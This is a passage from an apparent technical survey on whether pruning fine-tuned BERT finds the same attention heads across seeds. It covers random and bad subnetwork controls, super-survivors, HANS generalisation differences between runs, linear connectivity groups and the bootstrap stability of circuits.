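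If masks from one model agree almost perfectly across samples while masks from different seeds have a kappa of 0.2, the models depend on different heads. If kappa is about 0.2 in both comparisons, the pruning method can't reliably identify the important heads even in a single model, and the low agreement between seeds is no evidence that the models differ. In an intermediate case, the full grid of 400 masks would show how large each component is. Averaging a model's scores over all 20 samples would also reduce *b* and *e*, so agreement between seeds should rise if measurement error was lowering it.

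Two additions would test the mechanisms that magnify small differences. Removing one head at a time and recomputing the scores would reduce the harm from removing both members of a pair together. Researchers could also swap a head that survived only in the first run for one that survived only in the second. If the first model's accuracy stays the same, the two heads are interchangeable in that model.

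No study appears to have made this comparison for BERT, although researchers have since resampled the data used to find circuits in other models. Prasanna and colleagues report only the comparison between seeds. Choi and colleagues come close to the other half of the experiment by pruning repeatedly, but they don't report how much the masks overlap.

Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head on two test sets and found a correlation above 0.5 between the results, the nearest available figure for how consistent importance scores are between samples. If the scores had a correlation of exactly 0.5 between samples, kappa would be 0.33, barely higher than the best agreement between seeds. This estimate probably overstates the measurement error in the seed comparison, because the second test set contains different kinds of text and the change in accuracy after removing one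 head is a noisier measure than the gradient score.

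## Can the surviving parts do anything that other parts cannot?

In a fine-tuned BERT, the surviving heads and MLPs do the task better than an equal-sized set of other parts. Most of that advantage disappears if researchers fine-tune both sets again from their pre-trained weights, although it stays large on a few tasks. Prasanna and colleagues found both results in controls they ran alongside their comparison of seeds.

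### Three subnetworks of equal size

Three subnetworks were built for each run. The "good" subnetwork consists of the heads and MLPs that survived pruning. The "random" one consists of heads and MLPs drawn at random from the whole model. The "bad" one contains the parts that pruning removed, plus enough randomly chosen survivors to make it as large as the good one.

They then tested each subnetwork in two ways. In the pruned-only test, they switched off the rest of the model and kept the fine-tuned weights, which measures how much the trained model relies on the subnetwork. In the retrained test, they reset the subnetwork to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again with the rest still switched off, which measures what the subnetwork can learn. A head that did nothing useful in the original model can therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

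The table gives average scores over five runs for structured pruning. The last row averages all the tasks except WNLI.

| Task | Full model | Good, pruned-only | Random, pruned-only | Bad, pruned-only | Good, retrained | Random, retrained | Bad, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
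| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Eight tasks | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

### What the fine-tuned model relies on

Without retraining, the good subnetwork beats the random one and the random one beats the bad one on all eight tasks. The good subnetwork's lead is guaranteed by the design, because pruning selected it using the same examples it was tested on. The gap between the random and bad subnetworks is more informative, because it shows that importance scores contain some information about what a particular fine-tuned model uses, even though they favour different heads in different runs.

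The consistent order of the subnetworks across tasks is more convincing than the gap on any single task. On MNLI, for example, the good subnetwork beats the random subnetworks' average by only 0.12. That average has a standard error of about 0.085, because the random subnetworks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.19 across the five runs.

Prasanna and colleagues attribute this large spread to a poor match between the remaining parts and the task layer's starting weights. They also suggest that such mismatches are the fundamental cause of failed fine-tuning runs. But the pruned-only test involves no new training, so it can't show why training fails. Mosbach and colleagues later traced failed runs to the optimiser.

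Applying the mask from one run to the model from another would connect these controls to the question of stability, but that comparison is missing. On QNLI, a run keeps 85 heads on average. A random set of 85 would include about 50 of those heads, and a second run's mask would include about 61 if kappa were 0.3. We might therefore expect a borrowed mask to score between a random subnetwork and the model's own mask. A score close to that of the model's own mask would mean the two masks are interchangeable despite their differences.

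Random controls are now common in research on circuits, where the differences are often much larger. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs that had the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested keeping and removing random sets of edges in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. When the discovered circuit was just large enough to recover 85% of the model's behaviour, it beat random sets of the same size by 86 to 94 percentage points.

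Outperforming randomly chosen edges is an easier test than outperforming randomly chosen heads. A circuit made of edges works only if the edges form paths from input to output, which a small random sample seldom does. Keeping a random half of BERT's heads leaves the residual connections intact, and each remaining head still works as a unit.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a closer parallel to BERT, a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. The model has 16 heads, and the proposed circuit uses six of them. The circuit had an AUC of 0.953, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two hundred random six-head sets averaged 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible six-head sets would match or beat it. The circuit is therefore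 much better than a typical set but far from unique, and the paper concludes that the model is somewhat redundant.

### What other parts can learn

Retraining shrinks the good subnetwork's average lead over the random one from 15 points to about 3, and its lead over the bad one from 22 points to about 6. After retraining, the three subnetworks score within a point of one another on MNLI, and the random subnetwork scores higher than the good one on SST-2 and STS-B.

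The STS-B result probably reflects a single failed run. The good subnetwork's score there has a standard deviation of 0.23, which four runs near 0.85 and one near 0.34 would produce. On QNLI, the good subnetwork still leads the random one by 5 points and the bad one by 12. More training doesn't seem to close the gap between good and bad. When Prasanna and colleagues trained bad subnetworks for six passes over the data instead of three, the QNLI score went from 0.764 to 0.753, and the average over all tasks barely changed.

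The retrained test slightly favours the good subnetworks, because each one starts from the task-layer weights that were in place when pruning chose it. The published comparison doesn't include retraining with a new seed, which would show whether a mask is good for the task in general or only for one starting point.

On MRPC, the good subnetwork scores 0.77 after retraining, while the random and bad ones both average 0.68, the same as always giving the most common answer. This 9-point lead over the random subnetwork is the largest on any of the eight tasks, but it is uncertain because the random subnetworks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.21, and one failed run could account for most of the gap. The subnetworks barely differ on RTE, where all three score between 0.56 and 0.59, and always giving the most common answer scores 0.53.

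Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations for why the bad subnetworks learn so well. Even these parts may contain some knowledge of language, or the GLUE tasks may be easy enough for any sufficiently large model. They think the second is more likely, partly because the good subnetworks are unstable. But when they trained a BERT with random weights, cut down to the size of the bad subnetwork, its scores supported that explanation on only some of the tasks.

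| | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, trained | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Bad subnetwork, retrained | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

On SST-2 and QQP, a network with no pre-training comes close to the bad subnetwork's performance. On the other four tasks, the bad subnetwork does far better, so its pre-trained weights must contribute something. They may help because they are easier to train from, rather than because they contain knowledge of language. Chen and colleagues shuffled BERT's pre-trained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. According to Prasanna and colleagues, the shuffled weights did worse than the originals but better than random ones, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on where each weight is.

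### How much of a bad subnetwork consists of survivors?

If pruning keeps more than half of BERT, there are too few removed parts to build a bad subnetwork the same size as the good one, so the bad one must also include some surviving parts. Prasanna and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the two when they describe the bad subnetworks as the worst possible selection of BERT's parts for a task.

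On QNLI, runs keep an average of 85.2 of the 144 heads and 8.8 of the 12 MLPs. The next table shows what each subnetwork should then contain, assuming it has as many heads and as many MLPs as the good subnetwork.

| QNLI subnetwork | Survivors among its 85 heads | Survivors among its 8.8 MLPs | Share of its weights from survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85 | 8.8 | 100% |
| Random | 50 | 6.5 | 69% |
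| Bad | 26 | 5.6 | 54% |

More than half of the bad subnetwork's weights are in surviving parts, mainly because MLPs are so large. On CoLA, where runs keep 10.8 MLPs on average, about 9.6 of the bad subnetwork's 10.8 MLPs are survivors. The good performance of retrained bad subnetworks is therefore weak evidence that the discarded parts could do the task alone. It better supports the claim that many different mixtures of parts can learn the task, which is enough to explain why several masks could work equally well.

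### Magnitude pruning

The choice of what to keep matters much more when researchers prune individual weights. After retraining, the good subnetworks from magnitude pruning average 0.81 over the eight tasks, almost the same as the full model. The random ones average 0.62 and the bad ones 0.51. On MNLI, the good, random and bad subnetworks score 0.84, 0.76 and 0.62, compared with 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80 for structured pruning. Without retraining, the random and bad subnetworks do no better on average than always giving the most common answer.

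Chen and colleagues found the same with their own version of magnitude pruning. Random masks performed almost as well as the chosen ones only when they removed 10–20% of the weights, and even then not always.

The two methods' results differ partly because their controls contain different shares of survivors. Magnitude pruning on QNLI keeps roughly 53% of the prunable weights, so survivors make up only about a tenth of its bad subnetwork, compared with 54% for structured pruning. The methods also damage the model differently, because removing random weights disturbs the computation inside every head and MLP, while removing random heads leaves the other heads' weights unchanged.

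A similar contrast appears in newer language models. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruned models with models trained from scratch. When the models trained from scratch received as many tokens as the pruned models did after pruning, the pruned models performed better, though their lead shrank with heavier pruning. When the total budget was equal, the models trained from scratch could train for longer. They then outperformed models produced by structured pruning, but not models with individual weights removed. Selected weights seem to preserve more of what pre-training produced than selected blocks do. In BERT, however, the selected weights are nearly the same for every task.

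### Super-survivors

The super-survivors survived all five runs, so they are the natural candidates for parts that a task needs. Prasanna and colleagues tested them against two controls of the same size: a bad set of the parts least likely to survive, and a random set drawn from parts that were neither super-survivors nor in the bad set. Unlike the earlier bad subnetworks, these controls should contain no super-survivors.

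| Task | Super-survivors | Most common answer | Super-survivors, pruned-only | Super-survivors, retrained | Random, retrained | Bad, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 24 heads, 1 MLP | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CoLA | 34 heads, 9 MLPs | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| QNLI | 31 heads, 5 MLPs | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| MNLI | 40 heads, 4 MLPs | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
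| QQP | 23 heads, 3 MLPs | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 19 heads, 2 MLPs | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| MRPC | 28 heads, 4 MLPs | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| RTE | 11 heads, 2 MLPs | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Without retraining, the super-survivors can barely do most of the tasks. They score 0.34 on MNLI and 0.54 on SST-2, about the same as always giving the most common answer. On MRPC they score below that baseline, averaging 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Four runs that always give the less common answer and one that always gives the more common one would produce these figures.

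The parts that survive pruning in every run, the super-survivors, are therefore not enough by themselves, and each fine-tuned model also relies on parts that are pruned in some other runs. The super-survivors could still be important. They form a much smaller subnetwork than the one left after any single run, and a single run's subnetwork might perform just as badly if it were pruned to the same size. Removing only the super-survivors would test whether the models need them. The published experiments include neither comparison.

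After retraining, the super-survivors average 0.73 over the eight tasks, about 9 points below the full model. Prasanna and colleagues found that the random and bad sets did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks, and concluded that unique linguistic information is not why the super-survivors survive. Those six tasks include WNLI, which is unreliable, and MRPC and RTE, where similar scores mean little because every set is close to the baseline. Other parts clearly do about as well on the remaining three (MNLI, QQP and SST-2), but not on STS-B, CoLA and QNLI.

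STS-B is the clearest exception. With 24 heads and one MLP, the super-survivors reach 0.80, while the control sets reach 0.12 and 0.13, no better than the 0.14 from a larger BERT with random weights. By chance, only about six heads would survive all five runs on this task, so most of the 24 probably have high survival rates. The super-survivors also score higher before retraining, with 0.38 against 0.06 for both control sets.

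It isn't clear which of the 25 parts makes the difference. The only MLP among them is in the sixth layer, while the MLP least likely to survive is in the second. The gap between the two sets could come largely from their different MLPs. Researchers could test this by swapping only the MLPs and retraining.

The CoLA comparison may not be fair, although the gap looks just as large, at 0.49 against 0.15 and 0.13. Nine of the 12 MLPs are super-survivors, so only three are not. The controls must therefore have had fewer MLPs and fewer weights, or included some super-survivors. A shortage of MLPs might explain their low scores.

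On QNLI, the super-survivors score 0.83 and the bad set scores 0.57. This comparison is sound because the bad set can match the super-survivors in size. The random set scores 0.76, but its exact gap from the super-survivors is uncertain because the first two sets take five MLPs each, leaving only two for it.

The amount of training data may explain part of the pattern. STS-B and CoLA have fewer than 10,000 examples each, while MNLI, QQP and SST-2 have between 67,000 and 393,000. With enough examples, parts that start out less suitable may learn to do the same work. QNLI doesn't fully fit this explanation, since it has more examples than SST-2. Training the STS-B control sets on more data, or the MNLI sets on 7,000 examples, would test the explanation.

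### Do the survivors attend to grammar?

Super-survivors might also differ from other heads in what they attend to. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), by Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, sorted maps of BERT's attention into five types:

- Vertical: the head attends mainly to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of its parts.
- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
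- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of the two.
- Block: tokens attend to others within the same sentence, in tasks with two sentences.
- Heterogeneous: everything else.

Prasanna and colleagues reasoned that only heterogeneous heads could track a non-trivial relation between words, such as the one between a verb and its object. If so, the share of heterogeneous heads would be an upper limit on the share with an interpretable linguistic function.

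The researchers trained a small image classifier on 400 attention maps that people had labelled, then used it to classify maps from every head on 100 examples per task. A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to a head's output if its vector is short, so they also made a second version of the maps that multiplies each weight by the length of the transformed vector. They labelled 600 more maps to train a classifier for this version. On labelled data, the classifiers had average F1 scores of 0.81 for the raw maps and 0.74 for the adjusted ones. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

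Super-survivors were no more likely than other heads to have heterogeneous patterns (the correlation was 0.015 for the raw maps and 0.025 for the adjusted ones). In the raw maps, super-survivors had more block and vertical patterns than BERT's heads as a whole. Rogers reports in the essay for The Gradient that 30–40% of their patterns in the adjusted maps were still diagonal on most tasks.

Classification errors would weaken a real correlation but would be unlikely to hide a strong one. With 144 heads, the correlation's margin of error is about 0.16 either way, and pooling heads from several tasks would narrow it. The result is good evidence against a strong link between consistent survival and this type of attention pattern.

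Attention patterns are much weaker evidence about what the heads do. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced how much each input word contributes to a head's output, instead of where the head attends. The two can differ because vectors in later layers already contain information from surrounding words. When the paper measured contributions from the original words, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, and those heads behaved much like heterogeneous ones. A head that attends to a special token may therefore be collecting information about the whole sentence, so the share of heterogeneous heads isn't an upper limit. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also warns against treating attention patterns as explanations, partly because heads often attend heavily to the first token.

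The test also examines one head at a time. Prasanna and colleagues note that combinations of heads and MLPs could encode linguistic information that doesn't show up in individual attention maps.

The result appears to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that the last heads to survive pruning in a translation model had recognisable roles, partly because the two studies use different definitions. Voita and colleagues counted attention to a neighbouring word as a meaningful positional role, whereas the BERT test treats it as a diagonal pattern with no linguistic content. Many of BERT's super-survivors would be positional heads under the first definition.

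The pruning methods also differ, as Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt during pruning, while the BERT procedure kept the weights fixed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* argues that adaptation tends to leave interpretable heads, but that heads which change a lot no longer correspond clearly to the original ones, so their roles may be a product of the pruning. Likewise, if a head in a retrained BERT subnetwork learns a function after other heads are removed, it may not have performed that function in the full model.

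## Do runs with the same score solve the task in the same way?

On most tasks, the models that Prasanna and colleagues pruned scored nearly the same across seeds. But two models can reach the same score in different ways. If one run learns to compare the words in two sentences and another learns to use their grammar, they may well need different heads, which would explain why their masks differ. If every run does the task in the same way, the differences are more likely to come from redundant heads and errors in the importance scores.

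### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, varying only the task layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models got 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and 526 wrong, though some of those 526 arguably have the wrong label in the dataset.

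McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model can do well on MNLI by predicting that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but don't entail each other. HANS has only two answers, entailed or not entailed, so guessing would score 50%.

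The table covers the five kinds of pair that the word-overlap shortcut gets wrong. The examples are invented but follow the same patterns.

| Kind of pair | Example (not entailed) | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The cook visited the waiter → The waiter visited the cook | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The cook near the waiter saw the guests → The guests saw the waiter | 4% | 76% | 41% |
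| Relative clause | The cook saw the guest who the waiter called → The guest saw the waiter | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The cook saw the guest and the waiter → The guest saw the waiter | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The cook was helped by the waiter → The cook helped the waiter | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Runs that scored near 0% on subject-object swaps were answering "entailed" almost every time rather than guessing, since every run scored at least 93% when the words overlapped and "entailed" was correct. The runs also shared some weaknesses, such as passives, on which none scored above 4%.

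McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that the starting weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. They didn't look inside the models to check this.

### How much of the variation is noise?

Two runs can get different test scores even when neither model is better. Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2023) that much of the variation between runs comes from the limited number of test examples. Every run gets some borderline examples right and others wrong, more or less at random. Runs that happen to get more of them right score higher but have no advantage on new examples.

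To test this, Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

Jordan also derived an estimate of how much the runs differ in real quality, meaning their error rate on an unlimited supply of similar examples. If *n* is the number of test examples and *v_i* is the variance across runs in whether a model gets example *i* wrong, the estimated variance in quality is

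$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\right)$$

The sum is the variance we would see if mistakes on different examples were independent. Any variance beyond that comes from runs that do better or worse on many examples at once.

Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC:

| | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation in quality | Share of variance due to quality |
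|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

The BERT-large result is consistent with the failed runs studied by Dodge et al. and Mosbach et al. For BERT-base, choosing a good seed barely improves test scores. The 15% of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

The MNLI scores in the 100-run experiment look similar, with a range of 1.2 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Two runs disagree on 6.9% of examples. If their errors were independent across examples, this disagreement would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.19 points, so such noise could account for more than half of the variance in scores.

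Independent errors on individual examples can't explain how much HANS scores vary between runs. HANS has 1,000 examples of each kind, and average accuracy on subject-object swaps is 19%, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation is 17 points, which requires an average correlation of about 0.19 or more between a run's errors on different examples. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) reports this kind of correlation over the course of training. On HANS, predictions for whole groups of examples tended to change together, while on MNLI the correlations were uniformly low.

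Jordan found the same exception in image classifiers when the test data differed from the training data. The estimated standard deviation in quality was 0.034 points on the standard ImageNet validation photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan doesn't know why this happens. The two studies are compatible, because HANS also differs from the training data: MNLI contains few sentence pairs like those in HANS. Fine-tuned copies of BERT-base can be almost equally good at the task they trained on and still differ greatly on unfamiliar data.

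Jordan's theory of where the noise comes from assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% show cats. Under that assumption, two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong. On ordinary MNLI examples, BERT runs agree more than this theory predicts. Each run is wrong on about 16% of examples, but two runs disagree on only 6.9%. The runs share many of their mistakes, probably because they share pre-trained weights and some of the labels are wrong.

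### Do the runs fall into groups?

The HANS scores could vary smoothly from run to run, or the runs could belong to a few distinct types. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) investigated this by mixing the weights of pairs of models. For models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, a mixture has the weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1. If two runs have found versions of the same solution, their mixtures should also work. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates them:

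$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{\alpha}\left[L(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\right]$$

Juneja and colleagues applied this to all pairs of McCoy's 100 models, measuring the loss on 512 MNLI examples at steps of 0.1 in α. They measured the distance between two models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. A clustering algorithm then used these distances to divide the models into two groups.

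Mixing the weights of two models, like comparing their masks, makes sense only if the models' parts correspond. Juneja and colleagues looked for a better way to match the neurons within each head across runs, and found that the neurons already corresponded.

The groups contained 88 and 12 models. Their MNLI scores were similar, at 84.4% and 83.9%, but on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. The HANS gap is good evidence that the groups reflect a real difference between the models, because the algorithm formed them using only losses on MNLI.

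The smaller group treats a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The larger group is more sensitive to grammar, but it also relies on a shortcut, assuming that a sentence entails every clause inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't entail that the artist slept. Models in the larger group tended to do worse on such pairs. A model has to recognise clauses to make this mistake, so Juneja and colleagues take it as a sign that the model uses grammar.

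The published averages and standard deviations imply that group membership explains only about 30% of the variance in the word-overlap scores. Scores within the larger group still have a standard deviation of 11 points. The smaller group also does slightly worse on MNLI itself, by 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so its models may be a little less successful as well as different.

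The evidence from other tasks and models is mixed:

- On QQP, 100 new runs again formed two groups, but their F1 scores on a test set with reordered words were close, at 0.436 and 0.424.
- On CoLA, one run out of 48 stood apart from the rest, and it did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources.
- RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, showed no clear groups on MNLI.

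The groups also became much less distinct when Juneja and colleagues trained the task layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. With the rest of BERT frozen, training the task layer is a convex problem, so every run should reach nearly the same solution and start full fine-tuning with similar task-layer weights. This fits the earlier suggestion that the task layer's random starting weights help determine which heads a run relies on. Pruning models trained this way would show whether their surviving heads also agree more closely.

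### Seed effects in newer models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of compute. In the available results, the effect of the seed ranges from very small to large, depending on what researchers measure.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained recent language models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks trying to improve accuracy with new training data, then repeated one configuration with three seeds. On 1,000 questions, the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

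The low score reflects more than weaker reasoning, because 41% of that run's answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Its score on logic questions was 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how one seed change can move the logic score. In their example, the share of true statements that a model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same. They attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown", not to a loss of ability. On HANS, a whole class of answers also changes together.

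All three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so the seed had no visible effect on the behaviour the training was meant to produce. Three runs are enough to show that a bad seed can occur, but too few to estimate how often.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports much smaller seed effects in GPT-2, which was fine-tuned with five seeds on text meant to strengthen or weaken its preference for a particular sentence construction. The strengthening effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, while the control condition stayed between −0.02 and 0.06. Every predicted change went in the right direction with every seed.

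The contrast may depend on how much evidence the training data contain about the behaviour being tested. The GPT-2 data directly targeted the preference, and the Greek data consistently showed reasoning in Greek. MNLI provides little evidence about subject-object swaps, so runs can fit it equally well and still treat swaps differently. McCoy and colleagues similarly expect runs to be more consistent if the training data cover more kinds of sentence.

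Dataset size seems to be a poorer guide. In the RoBERTa-large experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the correlation between training-set size and agreement between runs was 0.41, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 tasks.

### Do runs that behave differently keep different heads?

A literature search found no study that compares which heads survive pruning in fine-tuning runs known to generalise differently. McCoy and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues didn't prune their models, and Prasanna and colleagues didn't test theirs on HANS.

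The closest evidence comes from pruning a single model many times. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and pruned it with 12 random seeds, using gradient descent to find masks that kept each subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's. This search involves random sampling, so it can produce different masks from the same model. The pruning never removed an MLP, so the subnetworks differed only in their attention heads.

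When the pruning target was half of the parts, all 12 subnetworks scored within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. Their HANS scores varied widely, ranging from 4.1% to 50.2% on pairs with an "if" clause, where the full model scored 33.0%. One subnetwork scored 50.2% on these pairs and 19.5% on subject-object swaps, while another scored 18.0% on the "if" pairs and 41.4% on the swaps.

Pruning the same fine-tuned model can therefore leave different heads. These heads may not be fully interchangeable, because replacing some with others can alter how the subnetwork handles unfamiliar sentences even when the MNLI score barely changes. Heads that seem redundant on a development set may still matter for other examples.

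Nine heads survived in all 12 subnetworks and in 12 smaller ones with 70% of the parts removed. Random masks would almost never share even one head across that many subnetworks. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences, the information the word-overlap shortcut depends on. The smaller subnetworks relied almost entirely on shortcuts.

These heads are also necessary for avoiding the shortcut. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed one of them, in layer 4, from the full model, accuracy on subject-object swaps fell from 86.7% to 45.4%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Removing three of them together lowered accuracy on the swaps to 3.6%. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the nine heads form a core that extracts simple features, and that other heads use its output to handle grammar.

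The core may be partly stable across fine-tuning runs. A second BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, had eight heads that survived in all of its subnetworks, and five of them were among the nine from MNLI. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 0.5 heads on average. Since the two models had different fine-tuning data, the shared heads probably got their role from pre-training. But the experiment used only one model per task, so it doesn't show whether another MNLI run would have the same nine heads.

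The full model's 86.7% on subject-object swaps is also higher than the best of McCoy's 100 runs. The full model trained for five passes over the data instead of three, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that HANS accuracy starts to rise long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. Some of McCoy's runs may have stopped at different points in that rise. But more training doesn't necessarily bring every run to the same solution. On QQP, Juneja and colleagues found that runs near the boundary between groups could drift into the larger one, while those well inside either group became more firmly part of it.

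McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 models, so researchers could prune them and compare kappa between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. Even a large difference would leave most of the disagreement between masks unexplained, because with groups of 88 and 12, only about 21% of pairs come from different groups.

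## Do newer methods and models give more stable subnetworks?

Some newer methods find very similar subnetworks each time they run, but most tests of this don't retrain the model. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again for every seed and kept the pruning data fixed. Recent circuit studies usually keep one trained model and either draw new examples or change only the random choices inside the search. High overlap in these studies shows that the search is reliable for that model, but another fine-tuning run could still rely on different parts.

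Fewer studies train several models. One trains the same vision model several times, much as in the BERT experiment, and another compares language models that started from unrelated random weights.

### New examples for the same model

An edge in a circuit carries the output of one part of a model to a later part. To score edges, researchers use pairs of inputs that call for different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". They run the model on the first input, replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the second input, and measure how far the output moves. Let *a_e*(*x*) be the signal on edge *e* for input *x*, *x′* the second input, and *Y* the output of interest, such as the preference for a plural verb. A first-order estimate of the effect is

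$$S_e\approx\left(a_e(x')-a_e(x)\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial Y(x)}{\partial a_e}$$

If the replacement signal is zero and *Y* is the loss, this is the estimate whose absolute value is used in BERT's importance score. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Researchers then average the scores over many pairs and keep the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

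*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examines how much these scores vary across inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact effects, and often exceeded the mean for the gradient estimate. Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 10% of the mean. As with BERT's heads, the effect of this error depends on how many edges lie near the cut-off.

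The paper then repeated the whole search on changed data. It covered GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a 2024 model with about a billion parameters) and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were choosing the right name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. In the table, circuit error is the share of examples on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

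| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Drawing new datasets from a broader distribution | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The first row uses the bootstrap, which makes a new dataset of the same size by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed. The results from 100 such datasets estimate how much the circuit would change if researchers had collected another sample of the same kind.

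Surprisingly, resampling changes the circuits more than paraphrasing does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* interprets this as sampling noise in individual edges on top of a more robust general mechanism. But the rows don't cover the same tasks, because the paper didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. In a separate comparison of settings on the instruction-following Llama, circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on 73–76% of examples, so leaving it out could by itself lower the average circuit error for paraphrasing.

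The circuits in that comparison were also tiny, with 3 to 33 edges. Replacing two edges in a seven-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 5/9, or 0.56. Changing the scoring method had a larger effect. On the name task, two versions of the score produced circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one edge, giving an index of 0.07.

The paper recommends that researchers report the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with the variation in circuit error. It tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and asks researchers to include a reliability warning for any circuit that scores lower. It also recommends testing other settings and corruption strengths.

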